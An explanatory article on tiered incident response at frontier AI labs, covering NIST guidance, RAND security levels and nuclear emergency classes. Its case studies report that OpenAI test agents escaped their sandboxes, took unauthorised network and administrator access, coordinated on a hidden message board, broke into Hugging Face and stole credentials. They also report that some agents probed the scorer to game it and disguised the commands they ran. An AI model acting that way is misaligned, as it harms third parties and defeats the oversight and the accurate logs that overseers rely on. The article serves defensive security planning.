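# Tiered Incident Response for Security Breaches at Frontier AI Labs

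## What is a tiered response to a security breach at an AI lab?

A tiered incident response is a plan that sorts security incidents by severity and specifies the actions to take at each tier, who is in charge and what powers that person has. Nuclear plants and corporate computer security teams use similar plans. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, need one because a stolen model requires different people and a faster response than an unusual login. As of 2026, tiered response is not established practice at these labs. They can draw on general guidance for computer incidents, a scale that grades how well a lab defends itself, and a growing number of proposals.

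### What a lab has to protect

Discussion usually begins with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, explains that the weights are the product of the vast computing power, data and technical improvements that go into training a frontier model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids this expense. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word).

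Model weights run to terabytes, so a lab has a fair chance of noticing or slowing an attempt to copy them out. It has no such chance with algorithmic secrets, the techniques and design know-how behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that these secrets sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on.

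A lab also depends on its training code and data, its checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training, from which a run can resume) and its compute (specialised chips and the machines around them). For each asset, security specialists ask what happens if an outsider reads it (loss of confidentiality), somebody alters it (loss of integrity) or the lab can no longer use it (loss of availability). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, makes confidentiality, integrity and availability the objectives of protection. The table gives illustrative examples of each loss for each asset, which do not come from any standard.

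| Asset | Confidentiality lost | Integrity lost | Availability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An outsider can run the model without the lab's safeguards | The model differs from the one the lab tested, perhaps with a hidden backdoor | The lab cannot serve or study the model |
| Algorithmic secrets | A rival reaches similar capabilities sooner and more cheaply | Researchers build on a falsified result | Know-how disappears along with records or staff |
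| Training code and data | An attacker learns the recipe, and where sabotage would hurt most | Poisoned data or altered code bends what the model learns | Training stalls |
| Checkpoints | Late in training, much the same as theft of the weights | Going back to a saved copy brings the damage back too | The lab has nothing sound to go back to and must repeat the work |
| Compute | An intruder reads weights and data as the chips process them | The machines run jobs that nobody authorised, or return wrong results | Training stops, or the lab finds that it cannot stop it |

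### Theft, sabotage and loss of control

Weight exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of a model's weights, is mainly a loss of confidentiality. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the task force's co-lead, said that whoever holds the stolen weights can remove the safety training, and that the lab loses all control over who uses the model and for what.

Sabotage by an insider, meaning a person or AI agent that does harm through access the lab legitimately gave it, attacks integrity. The damage can be slow and hard to see, such as a model that trains slightly worse than it should for months. Thiergart argued that sabotage becomes more tempting as rivals draw level, because a rival with an equally good model has less to gain by stealing the lab's. She also feared that once AI systems do much of the research, a lab set back at the wrong moment might never catch up. This second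 argument is conjecture, since such a race has no precedent, and she acknowledged that nobody knows whether the critical delay would be days or months.

Loss of control is a state in which the people responsible cannot reliably direct or stop a model, a training run or the compute it uses. An outside attacker could cause it by seizing the systems that manage the machines. So could a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues class such a model as a distinct form of insider threat because it may sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab's systems. Their draft contains no measures specific to this threat, because they reason that defences against hostile states also address much of it. They leave the rest to later versions.

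The three kinds of breach overlap. If a model sent its own weights to an outside server, the incident would be an insider breach, a theft and a loss of control at once, and for the first hours the lab's staff might see only an unexplained transfer of data. A response plan therefore has to work before anyone knows which kind of breach has occurred.

### How incident response ordinarily works

The standard American guidance comes from NIST, the US government's standards institute. Its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes events from incidents. An event is any observable occurrence involving computing assets, down to a single login. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers confidentiality, integrity or availability without lawful authority, or that breaks, or threatens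 to break, the law or the organisation's security rules. Because breaking the organisation's rules is enough, an AI agent that gets round a restriction at an AI lab has caused an incident even if nothing leaked.

Suppose that a machine with access to a checkpoint begins sending unusual amounts of data to an outside address at night. How well the lab responds depends on *preparation* done long before, when it wrote a policy, assigned roles, listed its assets and set up monitoring. *Detection* occurs when the monitoring produces an alert. In *analysis*, staff check whether the alert is real, compare it with criteria agreed beforehand and, if it meets them, declare an incident. They then estimate how far the incident extends. Nelson and colleagues call this one of the hardest parts of the job, and warn that a superficial search lets an intruder continue elsewhere unobserved.

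*Containment* stops the incident from spreading, here perhaps by disconnecting the machine from the network. *Removal* (which the guidance calls eradication) clears out malware, secures hijacked accounts, and fixes the flaw that let the intruder in. *Recovery* restores normal operation from clean copies, which can mean replacing the hardware of every compromised system if the attacker is very sophisticated. *Learning* uses what went wrong to improve preparation.

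NIST's previous edition, from 2012, presented these steps as a cycle that a specialist team completed once per incident. Incidents were rarer then, and most were over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the 2025 revision organizes the steps under six continuous functions. Govern, identify and protect cover preparation, while detect, respond and recover cover the incident itself. Organizations apply lessons as they learn them instead of waiting until the end.

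Nelson and colleagues also say that a team should rank incidents rather than handle them in order of arrival. The ranking should consider factors such as how critical the asset is, how far the attack has got, who seems to be behind it and whether the organisation can recover. Recovery is a major concern at an AI lab because a company can restore a database that attackers have encrypted from a backup, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of its weights.

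### Incident levels and response tiers

An incident level grades the severity of what has happened or may be happening. Levels might range from a suspected compromise to loss of control over weights, training or compute. A response tier is the set of actions, people and powers that a level triggers. Many organisations treat levels and tiers as the same thing, often without harm, but at an AI lab two equally severe incidents can need opposite responses. If weights are leaving the network, someone should cut the connection at once. If a researcher may be corrupting training runs, investigators may want to keep quiet for a while to learn what else the researcher has touched. Keeping levels and tiers separate also lets a lab revise its tiers as its staff and tools change, without changing what the levels mean to partners and regulators.

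Nelson and colleagues distinguish escalation, which adds people, resources or time to a response, from elevation, which brings in more senior management. A tier has to specify both. A lab could need escalation alone, for example when a dozen more engineers have to search logs for an intruder whom the security chief already has authority to expel.

A lab plans its tiered response in advance because some of the possible measures are expensive, such as stopping a training run, taking a product offline or locking researchers out of their systems. Early in an incident, the evidence for any of these is weak but the cost is certain, and the engineer on duty at night would not normally have the authority to spend that much of the company's money. Nelson and colleagues recommend that the policy name beforehand which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and include guidelines for judging severity.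 They add that staff can choose a containment measure more quickly when criteria already exist.

They also concede that nobody can write a detailed procedure for every situation. This is a reason to let triggers set the minimum response level and leave people free to choose a higher one. A trigger is an observable condition that requires a given level once it is met.

### Security levels grade defences, not incidents

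RAND's Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, are the best-known scale in this field and are easily confused with response tiers because of the similar names. They describe how capable an attacker a lab's defences could stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professionals who attack whatever target is easy. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies. SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies. Each level includes the ones below it.

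RAND built the scale by interviewing 32 experts and listing 38 ways of stealing weights, from password guessing to armed break-in. Experts rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each was for each class of attacker. RAND then generally assigned each defence to the level of the weakest attacker who could plausibly carry out the attack it was meant to stop. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states, so the evidence for the upper levels is weaker.

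According to Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

RAND based its widely used scale only on the theft of model weights. It excluded integrity and availability, as well as how to limit the harm after a model is stolen. A security level therefore indicates who is likely to get in, but not how to respond when someone does. It is still useful in an emergency, because a lab built to SL2 that finds a state agency on its network has little reason to assume that its remaining defences held.

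There is little public evidence of where labs stand on the scale, and the most direct evidence is more than a year old. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. She based this on her own impression from working with the companies and noted that no public source gives the answer.

The evidence from 2026 is indirect. The draft standard, dated March, treats SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029 and finds that commercial AI chips still lack protections that SL5 would require. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) describes a timeline of five years or more for reaching SL5. Both documents suggest that no lab is at SL5 now, but neither helps distinguish a lab at SL2 from one at SL4.

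### How much priority experts give to response plans

*AI Security Priorities* is also the most systematic attempt so far to rank response planning against other AI security needs. The authors, most of them from RAND and the security firm Irregular, started with five scoping interviews and a preliminary list of 60 projects. A workshop of 14 people from industry, government and civil society added to the list and scored each project for importance. Seven more experts scored the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts to address it. Each project's cost-effectiveness was its average importance divided by the product of its average effort and one more than the number of existing efforts.

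Incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness in the published list. They were fourth by raw score, but the list omits auditing protocols, which scored higher, because those already appeared among the most important projects. Response playbooks fell far short of the top ten for importance, scoring 11.5 against 35.2 for the tenth-place project. The panel seems to have considered them cheap and neglected more than vital.

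Three people changing their minds could have closed that margin. The five-point marks were converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single top mark in a panel of a dozen raises the average by about eight points.

In the study's most quoted claim on this subject, Gekker and colleagues write that model theft, attacks on model integrity, manipulated inputs and misalignment incidents "fall largely outside existing frameworks" and lack clear routes for detection, attribution or repair. This is the judgement of the specialists who wrote the section on incident response, not a result of the study's scoring. It may be a little too strong for theft, since NIST's steps for finding and expelling an intruder apply to a lab unchanged. It is more convincing for a misaligned model, because the model that responders need to contain may also be running on the machines they use.

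The section proposes playbooks for each role in the AI supply chain. A model developer's playbook would specify when to freeze fine-tuning, withdraw access to a model or return to a known-safe checkpoint, and who may order these steps. The section also recommends testing these plans in exercises before they are widely adopted.

Several of the authors declare financial interests. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI labs, and two of them co-founded the company and hold equity in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. RAND had the paper reviewed by independent reviewers who knew about these interests. Among the recommendations that match what Irregular sells, the disclosure lists specifications for security testing, which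 rank one place above response playbooks, but not the playbooks themselves.

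## What breaches have AI labs had, and how did they handle them?

Most public evidence about incident response at AI labs comes from one case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Both companies later published timelines, and outside researchers examined part of the record. Far less is public about a 2023 intrusion into an OpenAI staff forum and three breaches that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed at the end of July 2026.

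### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The public learned of the breach only in July 2024, when Cade Metz reported it in The New York Times, citing people familiar with the incident.

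According to Metz, executives told the staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not consider it a threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The company did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

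The first of these reasons suits an ordinary data breach better than a theft of research ideas. A severity scale based only on customer data would rank this incident near the bottom, although algorithmic secrets are among the most valuable things a lab has. The second reason depends on knowing who the hacker was, which is hard for a company to establish alone. Law enforcement could have helped check this. Nothing public contradicts the executives' belief, but nobody outside the company could test it at the time.

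### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach began during tests with ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran its models as agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own, inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Two models took part in the breach: GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage.

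The first signs came two months earlier, during training. In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when one agent left a note in a shared software store asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and began using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also gained internet access they should not have had. An internal team noticed both developments at about that time.

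On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents had obtained administrator access to the store the day before and kept using it for another week, until their activity overloaded the store and took it down late on 4 July.

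The outage prompted a response that the alert had not. On 5 July responders opened a security incident, discovered the unauthorised administrator access, took the store offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. The next day OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and started a new message board.

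Two groups of OpenAI employees had seen the message board before the 5 July incident, one in late May and the other on 27 June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account that accompanied the technical report, acknowledges that the leaders handling the incident were not aware of the board or its significance. They repaired a compromised server without asking what had compromised it or whether another attempt would follow. NIST's guidance warns against this kind of narrow search.

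Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI put it more mildly, accepting that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### How Hugging Face caught the intruders

The agents found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet and used them together with flaws in the company's systems. They extracted the first secrets from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday 11 July. Later that day they began running their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

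Hugging Face detected the intrusion without any warning from OpenAI. The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), credits a detection system in which a language model sorts security alerts to separate real signals from noise. The company published a fuller timeline on 27 July. However, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the technology firm noze, several layers of monitoring produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were rated less severe than they should have been, and nobody understood the full attack while it was happening. The agents' last recorded action came on the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut network access and about two and a half days after the first secrets leaked.

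Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked and replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It told the public on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible or whether the intruders had touched customer data. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, probably because much of the intrusion happened on a weekend. According to noze's breakdown, 7,677 of roughly 17,600 recorded actions took place on the Saturday.

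*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later finding that the only customer content taken was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test. OpenAI reported that its agents also downloaded four private code repositories belonging to Hugging Face and collected credentials for the company's cloud services, internal network and messaging platform.

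### When commercial models refused to help

The investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events and wanted AI models to do much of the reading. They first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models at first. noze reports that the July timeline identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and Fortune (2026) also pointed to Anthropic.

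The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on the company's own machines. Hugging Face estimated that using the model let the team finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running it locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and noze relays that a simple scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after decoding the traffic. If Hugging Face had revoked only the credentials that scan found, most of the stolen ones could have kept working.

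Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test, before an incident, a capable model that they can run themselves. An AI lab already has such models and can remove the filters, but the best model available for the analysis may be closely related to the one under investigation. In this case, OpenAI's leading commercial model took part in the attack.

### How OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible

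On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had carried out the breach.

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's research network. Responders saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. They traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping its test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of an underlying server.

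The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach, and it recognised the name of an OpenAI server from its investigation. This exchange, which Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, was how the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident.

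OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Immediately after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally", so readers could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack itself. The August timeline supports only the claim that OpenAI noticed later activity in its own network and learned of the connection to the attack by talking to Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had detected nothing, its first warning would probably have been OpenAI's request on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

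### What OpenAI shut down, and in what order

OpenAI stopped the tests first. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. That day they also blocked all ExploitGym runs, sharply reduced outgoing network traffic and cut the research environment off from the software store.

OpenAI contained the research model later. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving its model family and locked down the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which the shutdown reported on 23 July had missed and which had been handling a small amount of traffic. Full containment therefore took ten days from the alert. A lab that wants to stop a model quickly needs a current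 list of every copy and where it runs. OpenAI has since started building tools to find and halt test runs across the company.

The technical report identifies only some of the people who made the decisions. On-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. From 20 July, OpenAI ran a company-wide response that reported to executives, with help from outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI also regularly briefed its board's Safety and Security Committee. The report does not identify who approved the restart on 7 July, which turned out to be the most damaging decision. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a return to normal operation. It also plans to set severity-based triggers for escalating incidents that involve misaligned behaviour by models.

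Under one new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own reconstruction, made after it improved the monitoring with knowledge of what happened. An earlier alert might not have been enough, because staff received an alert on 27 June, investigated it correctly and let the agents continue.

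### How much outsiders could verify

OpenAI released information in stages. Three days after OpenAI's first statement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail. On 28 July OpenAI revealed that the agents had used accounts on four other services. It presented a timeline at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published the full technical report on 26 August, five weeks after the first statement.

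An independent study appeared the same day. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most took no part.

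METR and Redwood also revised OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents were trying to steal test solutions. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, because they had already found a way to produce the answers but expected the scorer to reject them. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

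The most troubling finding for responders is that in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent made it look as though it had run a different command from the one it really ran. METR described all the cases it saw as small in scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, an investigator who relied on the transcripts alone would have been misled in places.

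The study has clear limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, although the researchers said they noted any redaction important to their conclusions. The researchers used often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It also acknowledged that some of its editing decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in. There is independent support for the number of agents involved, but the study did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, so the account of who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, comes only from the company. Hugging Face's records can confirm only the events on its side.

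Hugging Face made a police report before it knew who the culprit was. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the American computer crime law.

### Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July 2026

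Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. The news agency Anadolu reported that the cases dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

At least three months therefore passed between the earliest breach and the public announcement. The timing suggests that OpenAI's case may have prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests, but this is a guess. In both companies' cases, outsiders suffered the consequences of tests that were supposed to be contained.

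The Decoder reported in July 2026 that METR had documented dozens of lesser incidents across all the major AI companies, and wanted the companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to independent investigation. Until they do, the public cases are a poor guide to how often labs stop an incident early, because a company that does so has little reason to publish anything.

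### How long each step took

| Case | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Executives tell staff, April 2023 | Press reveals the intrusion, July 2024 | About 15 months |
| Anthropic evaluations | Earliest breach, April 2026 | Public disclosure, 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI, before the Hugging Face breach | A team sees agents' messages and internet access, about 26 May | Software store taken offline, 5 July | About 40 days |
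| OpenAI, before the Hugging Face breach | Network alert, 27 June | Software store taken offline, 5 July | 8 days |
| Hugging Face breach, victim's side | First secrets leak, 11 July | Hugging Face cuts access, 13 July | About 2½ days |
| Hugging Face breach, victim's side | Hugging Face cuts access, 13 July | Public disclosure, 16 July | 3 days |
| Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's side | First secrets leak, 11 July | Alert that leads to a shutdown, 19 July | 8 days |
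| Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's side | Alert, 19 July | First test runs stopped, 19 July | About 5½ hours |
| Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's side | Alert, 19 July | Link to Hugging Face found and the victim told, 20 July | 1 day |
| Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's side | Link found, 20 July | Public disclosure, 21 July | 1 day |
| Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's side | Alert, 19 July | Last known checkpoint shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

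OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. It lost far more time before that, when employees had noticed something strange but nobody had classed it as a serious incident. Clear triggers could shorten that delay if staff were required to act on them.

Weekend response appears to be another weakness. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday, as did the busiest day of the attack on Hugging Face. Four dates are weak evidence of a pattern, but agents run at the same speed all week, and a response plan that depends on senior people being at their desks will fail on weekends.

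### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

As of early October 2026, no lab or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights, meaning weights the developer has not released. Prosecutors have charged employees over other AI secrets. OpenAI's technical report describes no copying of weights during the July incident. The company moved the research model's checkpoints into restricted storage and began changing the encryption keys that protect them.

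This silence is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A thief would copy the weights and leave the originals in place, so nothing would stop working. It took an outage for OpenAI's responders to treat the agents' activity as a security incident, and a careful thief would not cause one. That breach also affected Hugging Face, which had its own monitoring and announced what it found. But when someone copies a model's weights, usually only the lab could notice.

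Neither the attacker nor the lab has much reason to disclose a breach. A state that has obtained a rival's model gains more by using it quietly, and OpenAI's executives kept the 2023 intrusion from the public for more than a year. The size of the weights gives a lab some chance of spotting their transfer, as RAND argued, but detection helps only if somebody acts on the alert. OpenAI's agents were easier to find than a professional spy would be, because they left written messages in a shared system and, by the company's own assessment, made little effort to hide from human reviewers. Even so, almost eight weeks passed between the first message and the first security incident.

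## How do nuclear sites and other sectors grade security events?

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs, but no known rule required them to class these as an incident. In contrast, US federal regulations require each nuclear power plant to have a standard scheme that assigns observable conditions to one of four emergency classes. The class determines what people on and off the site do next. Plants also report security events to their regulator under a second system with its own deadlines. European banks and national health authorities use other designs that address some of the nuclear scheme's weaknesses.

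### The four nuclear emergency classes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, groups emergencies by their actual or possible consequences and by the response they require. The table summarizes the definitions in the NRC's *Emergency Classification*.

| Class | State of the plant | Security event | Main actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety could deteriorate | A threat to the site | Operators get ready and begin handling the event systematically |
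| Alert | Safety has deteriorated substantially, or could | An attack that could threaten staff or damage equipment | Emergency staff stand by, and outside authorities receive current information |
| Site Area Emergency | Major functions that protect the public have failed, or probably will | Deliberate damage that could disable vital safety equipment or block access to it | Staff open the emergency centres, monitoring teams go out, evacuation staff take up their posts and the government updates the public |
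| General Emergency | Serious damage to the reactor core has occurred or soon will, and radiation could escape uncontrolled | Plant staff lose physical control of the site | Pre-planned measures to protect the public begin, with continuous radiation monitoring |

In the first three classes, the NRC expects any radiation beyond the site to stay below the doses at which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advises protecting the public. It expects a release to exceed those doses only in a General Emergency. In each class, people prepare for the next one. During a Site Area Emergency, for example, the staff needed for an evacuation are already at their posts, although nobody has ordered one.

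Sites that could do less harm use fewer classes. Fuel factories and other holders of nuclear material use only the Alert and the Site Area Emergency. The previous edition of the industry's guidance, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), allowed a closed plant to use only the two lowest classes if it showed that no credible event would cause a significant release beyond its boundary. A small AI developer could shorten its scale on the same principle.

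### How a condition becomes a declaration

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, completed the seventh revision of this guidance in September 2024. The NRC endorsed it a year later in *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025). A draft of the revision, also titled *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*, sets out the steps.

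The process starts with an initiating condition, an event or plant state that fits the definition of one of the classes, such as the loss of all alternating-current power. An emergency action level specifies what operators must observe to know the condition exists, in this case that the power has been out for more than 15 minutes while the reactor is hot. The shift manager then declares a Site Area Emergency, and the actions in the table follow. Partial failures that could lead to a total loss of power count as an Unusual Event or an Alert. NEI placed the total loss in a higher class because risk studies had found that long power cuts contribute significantly to the chance of core damage at many reactors.

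The NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* describes emergency action levels as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers". Some directly measure the danger to the public. A projected dose of more than 10 millirem at or beyond a specified point requires an Alert, more than 100 millirem requires a Site Area Emergency, and more than 1,000 millirem requires a General Emergency. These doses are 1%, 10% and 100% of the lowest dose at which the EPA advises protecting the public early in an accident.

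Other triggers depend on how many barriers still hold. Three barriers keep radioactive material from escaping: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's cooling system and the containment building. If the first two have failed and the third might, the plant declares a General Emergency, even if its dose calculations still indicate a lower class. This gives the authorities time to act before a release. An AI lab has no instrument that measures the harm from a stolen model, so counting failed defences would probably suit it better than measuring consequences.

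Other triggers are specific events, such as an earthquake, a toxic gas leak or an attack. Some security triggers depend on which guarded area the attackers have reached. The shift manager can also declare an emergency on judgement alone if the consequences seem to fit the definition of an emergency class.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) has continued to shorten its list of triggers. According to its *NEI 99-01 Revision 7 Change Summary* (2024), one deleted trigger required staff to collect liquid samples in the field and analyse them in a laboratory, which could take hours, while the regulations allow 15 minutes. NEI deleted another because ordinary staff could handle the very minor release it described. It also moved a trigger about radiation blocking access to equipment from Alert to Unusual Event, because an Alert would have called in the full emergency organisation unnecessarily.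 Overreacting at a nuclear plant can itself cause harm, since an evacuation can hurt people.

### Deadlines, upgrades and retractions

Once the signs of an emergency are available to qualified staff, the plant has 15 minutes to assess them, choose a class and declare it. It must then be able to notify state and local agencies within another 15 minutes. A separate federal rule requires the plant to tell the NRC within an hour of the declaration.

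If a trigger depends on an analysis, the first 15 minutes start when the results arrive. This could encourage delay, so the NRC expects plants to be able to start and finish such analyses within a reasonable time. If a condition must last 15 minutes before it counts, that period and the time allowed for declaring run at the same time. The manager should declare as soon as it is clear that the condition will probably last that long.

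NEI stresses that the 15 minutes are not a grace period in which to fix the problem and avoid a declaration. But if an operator fixes it before the manager has finished the assessment, the plant need not declare that condition. Suppose backup pumps fail to start and a reactor begins to lose its ability to shed heat, which would warrant an Alert. If an operator starts the pumps by hand and cooling recovers before the assessment is finished, the Alert no longer applies. A lab that copied this exception without the rule against stalling would give its staff a reason to delay declaring an incident while they tried to fix it.

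Planned work that meets a trigger needs no declaration as long as it proceeds as planned and within the limits of the plant's licence. AI labs need a similar exemption because security tests set off alarms on purpose, but the condition is just as important. In OpenAI's case, the exemption would have lapsed when agents started using a software store as a message board, which was not part of the test.

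If several triggers apply at once, the plant uses the class of the most severe one, so two Alert triggers still make an Alert. The plant raises the class when a more severe trigger applies, and may lower it once the condition behind the highest class has gone and the plant has met any further requirements in the site's plan. It can also end the emergency outright or move into recovery.

If staff discover an emergency only after it is over, they do not declare it, but they report it to the NRC within one hour of discovery and inform state and local agencies. This is reasonable for a pressure reading that has returned to normal, but it would be a poor rule for stolen weights because they remain dangerous long after the transfer ends. A lab that discovered a theft months later would still need its full response.

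A plant may retract an emergency notification. Inspectors can still examine how the plant responded, and they judge the decision to declare the emergency by the information operators had at the time. A manager who declares an emergency on good evidence is therefore unlikely to be faulted if the alarm proves false. NEI updated its guidance on retraction in the seventh revision, based on experience at plants.

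The wider emergency-planning rules may soon loosen. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting all reactor types use performance-based emergency planning, which focuses on results instead of prescribed methods. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

### Why nuclear sites report security events separately

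The second system covers what a site must report to the NRC about its security. The NRC's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023) sorted these reports by urgency. The table follows the NRC's accompanying Regulatory Guide 5.62, *Physical Security Event Notifications, Reports, and Records* (2022), which received a limited revision in 2024. The table omits separate rules for the theft of weapons and for shipments.

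| Deadline | What the site reports or records |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | An actual or imminent attack, the start of a security response under the site's contingency plan, or a warning of an attack within the next 12 hours |
| 1 hour | Reason to believe that someone has committed, attempted or threatened a significant security event, or a warning of an attack more than 12 hours away |
| 4 hours | An event that has affected the site's security |
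| 8 hours | A failure in the site's security programme |
| 24 hours, in a log only | Less significant events and weaknesses |

Most notifications also require a written report within 60 days. Sites don't automatically send the log to anyone, but NRC inspectors can read it when they visit. The log therefore keeps a record of minor events, in which someone might later notice a pattern, without requiring a phone call for each one.

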